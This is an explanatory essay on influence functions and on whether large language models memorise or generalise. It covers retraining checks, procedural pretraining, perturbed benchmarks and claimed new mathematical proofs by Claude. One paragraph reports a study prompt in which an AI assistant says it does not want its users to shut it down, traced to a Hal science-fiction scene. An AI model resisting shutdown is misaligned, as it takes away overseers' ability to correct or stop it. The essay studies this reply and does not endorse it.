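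For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and always predicts w. Its training answers are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each answer y is (w - y)²/2. The average loss is lowest at w = 3. H is 1 and the gradient for the answer 6 is -3, so that answer's influence on w is 3. The estimated effect of removing it is therefore to change w by -3/3 = -1, to 2, but w would actually fall to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is poor because the removed answer was a third of the data. With 1,000 training answers, the estimated change would be only 0.1% too small.

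Language models require further approximations because the formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and developers usually stop before then. Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation that never curves downwards and λ adds a little curvature in every direction. The result estimates what would happen if the finished model trained a little more on the document, with penalties for changing its weights or its outputs on other data. This is narrower than estimating what the model would have been like if it had never seen the document.

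G is also too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of G has a trillion entries. A method called EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Together these have only two million entries. EK-FAC then measures the curvature along each of the million directions that the two matrices define. To save more computation, Grosse and colleagues included only the MLP blocks' weights and searched only part of the training data.

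Because the estimates describe small changes around the final weights, Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit. In the modular addition model, for instance, the estimates might not show which sums caused the circuit to develop.

### Facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues conclude that typical answers from large language models don't come from memorising a handful of text sequences, because the answers they studied depended on many documents. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. They also measured the influence of individual sequences on eight answers from a 52-billion-parameter model. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of the sequence multiplied the answer's probability by e (about 2.7). Influences above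 0.1 were rare, and none was above 1.

Larger models also drew on text that was less obviously similar. One test used an AI assistant's reply that it didn't want its users to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of text with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. When the researchers divided the influence between layers, the matches were most abstract in the middle layers and closer to the wording in the lowest and highest layers.

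However, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a text saying "The capital of France is Paris" would have much more influence than one saying "Paris is the capital of France". Both texts state the same fact, so the model is doing something closer to learning which words follow which than to learning the fact itself.

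*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare recall with reasoning. For each of two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, it ranked five million training documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The table shows how often the correct answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents.

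| Model | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The difference may be partly because answers to the reasoning questions are rare. In a random subset of the documents, the researchers found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions outside the top 500 documents. But they found a complete answer to only one of these questions, and only three steps for all the slope and equation questions combined. The arithmetic steps are therefore the best evidence that answers had little influence even when they were available.

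A document that influenced one reasoning question usually had a similar influence on other questions of the same type. This was true for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most factual questions. The pattern was mostly absent for similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, although the format of the written steps explained some of the pattern in the reasoning questions. For the slope questions, the influential documents often explained the method. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

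Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from these documents instead of retrieving answers. They acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens could have missed rare documents with a large influence. They think this is unlikely for simple sums, and the relevance of the documents they found supports this view. But they left out the attention weights and the fine-tuning data, so the ranking only partly explains where the answers came from.

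### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence functions may not find the right documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. They blame approximations, incomplete training and the definition of influence itself, which relies on changes in a model's weights even though these don't always produce matching changes in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the data. More encouragingly, Ruis and colleagues found that removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number of random documents.

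Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They looked at test cases that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong. A good attribution method should trace these cases to the removed sentences.

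The best method's success varied greatly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences had the right pattern. The figure was at most 51% for words like "anymore", which usually need a negative, at most 35% for facts, and at most 30% for words like "himself". A simple keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" every time.

Retraining also shows directly which training sentences a model needed. Without the sentences that used words like "anymore" correctly, a model's accuracy on pairs such as "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had not learned the rule from other sentences. But in an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, models learned to accept phrases like "a beautiful five days" even after the researchers had removed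 all such phrases from training, apparently by learning from related constructions.

The results for facts were less clear. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. The model trained on Wikipedia had answered about 660 of the tested facts correctly. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong but still got about 400 right. Some of the relevant sentences may have escaped the filter, but a model can also reach the right answer by guessing a likely one or inferring it from related facts. Among the most influential sentences, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

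These models are far smaller than the ones Ruis and colleagues studied, so the percentages may not apply to large models, but they do show that a high influence score isn't enough to establish what a model learned from a document. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) similarly warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete account. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) goes further by changing the training data to test whether particular examples affect how circuits form, an effect that ordinary influence functions are likely to miss.

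### Does following a procedure count as interpolation?

Suppose a model has seen two worked slope problems. A line from (0, 0) to (1, 12) has a slope of 12, and a line from (0, 0) to (3, 12) has a slope of 4. For a new line from (0, 0) to (2, 12), averaging the two known answers gives 8, but the right answer is 6. A model that gets 6 by dividing 12 by 2 has used the method the examples share, so it isn't interpolating in the sense of averaging answers by similarity.

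This could still be interpolation along a manifold, since the slope changes smoothly as the end of the line moves from x = 1 to x = 3. But a model that had learned to divide would produce the same smooth changes, so the two explanations predict different results only when the new numbers are far from the familiar ones. Ruis and colleagues chose questions that the models could already answer reliably and didn't test how far the procedures would extend.

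Influence scores can't show whether a model copies its training examples or has learned a procedure, because they measure similarity between gradients. If H is replaced with the identity matrix, the score has the same size as the dot product in Domingos's path kernel, calculated only at the end of training. The earlier model y = wx learned everything from a single example, yet it correctly doubles any number, so concentrated influence doesn't prove that a model copies. Widespread influence doesn't prove that a model has learned a procedure either, since the model that always predicts the average of 1, 2 and 6 depends on all three examples and has learned no rule except averaging.

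Training a model on procedures with no everyday content tests more directly whether procedures transfer. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved later training in several of these areas. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different kinds of procedural data improve different algorithmic skills.

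The abstract sequences don't contain answers to questions about language or code, so similar content can't explain these benefits. Training on the sequences might instead teach the layers general operations, such as copying a token from an earlier position. A model could use such an operation to carry out a rule or to find similar examples in its prompt. The benefits therefore show that the model learns something more general than answers, but not how it uses what it learns.

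### Changing familiar problems

Researchers can also look for copied answers by changing a problem slightly. If three bags hold four apples each and someone eats two apples, 10 are left. With five bags, 18 are left. A model that has memorised the original answer will output 10 both times, while one that has learned the method should do equally well on both versions.

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) generates new versions of school maths problems by changing their names and numbers. Models of that time often did worse when only the numbers changed, and worse still when the problem included an irrelevant detail. This suggested that they relied partly on familiar patterns, but those models are now well out of date.

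Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four. Each group has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

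The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to solve the problems but didn't do so reliably.

Some of this drop would occur even if the variants made no difference. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and 16 in a row only 61%. To find out whether the variants cause mistakes, researchers need to compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on repeated attempts at the same question. If the model does equally well on both, its mistakes are probably random slips rather than failures to recognise the problem in a new form.

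Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text problems. A model that miscounts mugs may be able to count but represent the picture poorly. Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions because at least one of five earlier models had failed them at least once in four attempts, so the results show where models are weak but don't measure how often they fail on easy questions in general.

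The test used newly written questions, so the high scores are evidence against simple retrieval. But a new question can still resemble thousands of older ones. Unlike Gray's parity experiment, the test doesn't identify the nearest training examples or check whether their answers would lead to a mistake.

### New mathematics

An open problem is a harder test, because nobody has written down a correct solution for a model to copy. In December 2026, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps at least one line through the origin into itself. For example, the transformation that turns (x, y) into (2x + y, 3y) sends every point on the x-axis to another point on the x-axis. The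 problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which have well-defined lengths and angles. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, if the space is complex and separable, maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero vector alone and the whole space.

Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. Claude's work also included a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three proof checkers, and confirms that the formal statement matches the original problem.

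In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators of this kind on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. Copying the answer from that work would give "no". But in 2023, Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space, which would make the answer "yes". A lucky guess could therefore have produced the right answer, but not the specific operator and the proof that it works.

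This rules out retrieving a known solution or changing a few details of one, but not recombining known techniques, which Howard would probably still count as staying within the training distribution. Another of Claude's results, on the Riemann hypothesis, shows how much a new proof can depend on earlier work. The hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Claude raised the proportion known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic explains that it did this by combining several results from other mathematicians. The main new step was to treat a whole space of functions together, instead of separating the parts that behave differently.

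In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked on it with Claude and that it runs to more than 250,000 pages. Because a mathematician took part, the model's contribution is harder to determine than in the invariant subspace case. Claude also wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic says closely follows Andrew Wiles's original proof. Translating a known argument into Lean takes great skill, but it isn't evidence that a model can find a new argument.

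Search may also explain part of this success. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof on each attempt, and a checker rejects all the invalid ones. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is over 99%. Such efforts can be very large. For the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a team of agents wrote about six billion tokens in just under two weeks.

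But a checker can't make up for very poor suggestions. If a proof has 100 steps and there are 50 choices at each, random guessing has about one chance in 10^170 of finding it. The model has to make useful steps far more likely than chance would, even in a problem it has never seen solved. So a model that uses search still has to generalise, though not as well as it would without search.

A long proof also takes many forward passes, and what the model writes in one pass becomes input for the next. Very simple steps can therefore produce a general method. For example, adding two numbers by hand requires only a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. Someone who only looks up entries and writes down the results can still follow the general rule for addition and add numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has added before.

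In the same way, a model might interpolate at each step of a proof and still reach a result far from anything in its training data. Or it might apply a more general rule within a single forward pass. The finished proof would look the same in either case, so we can't tell from it which happened inside the layers.
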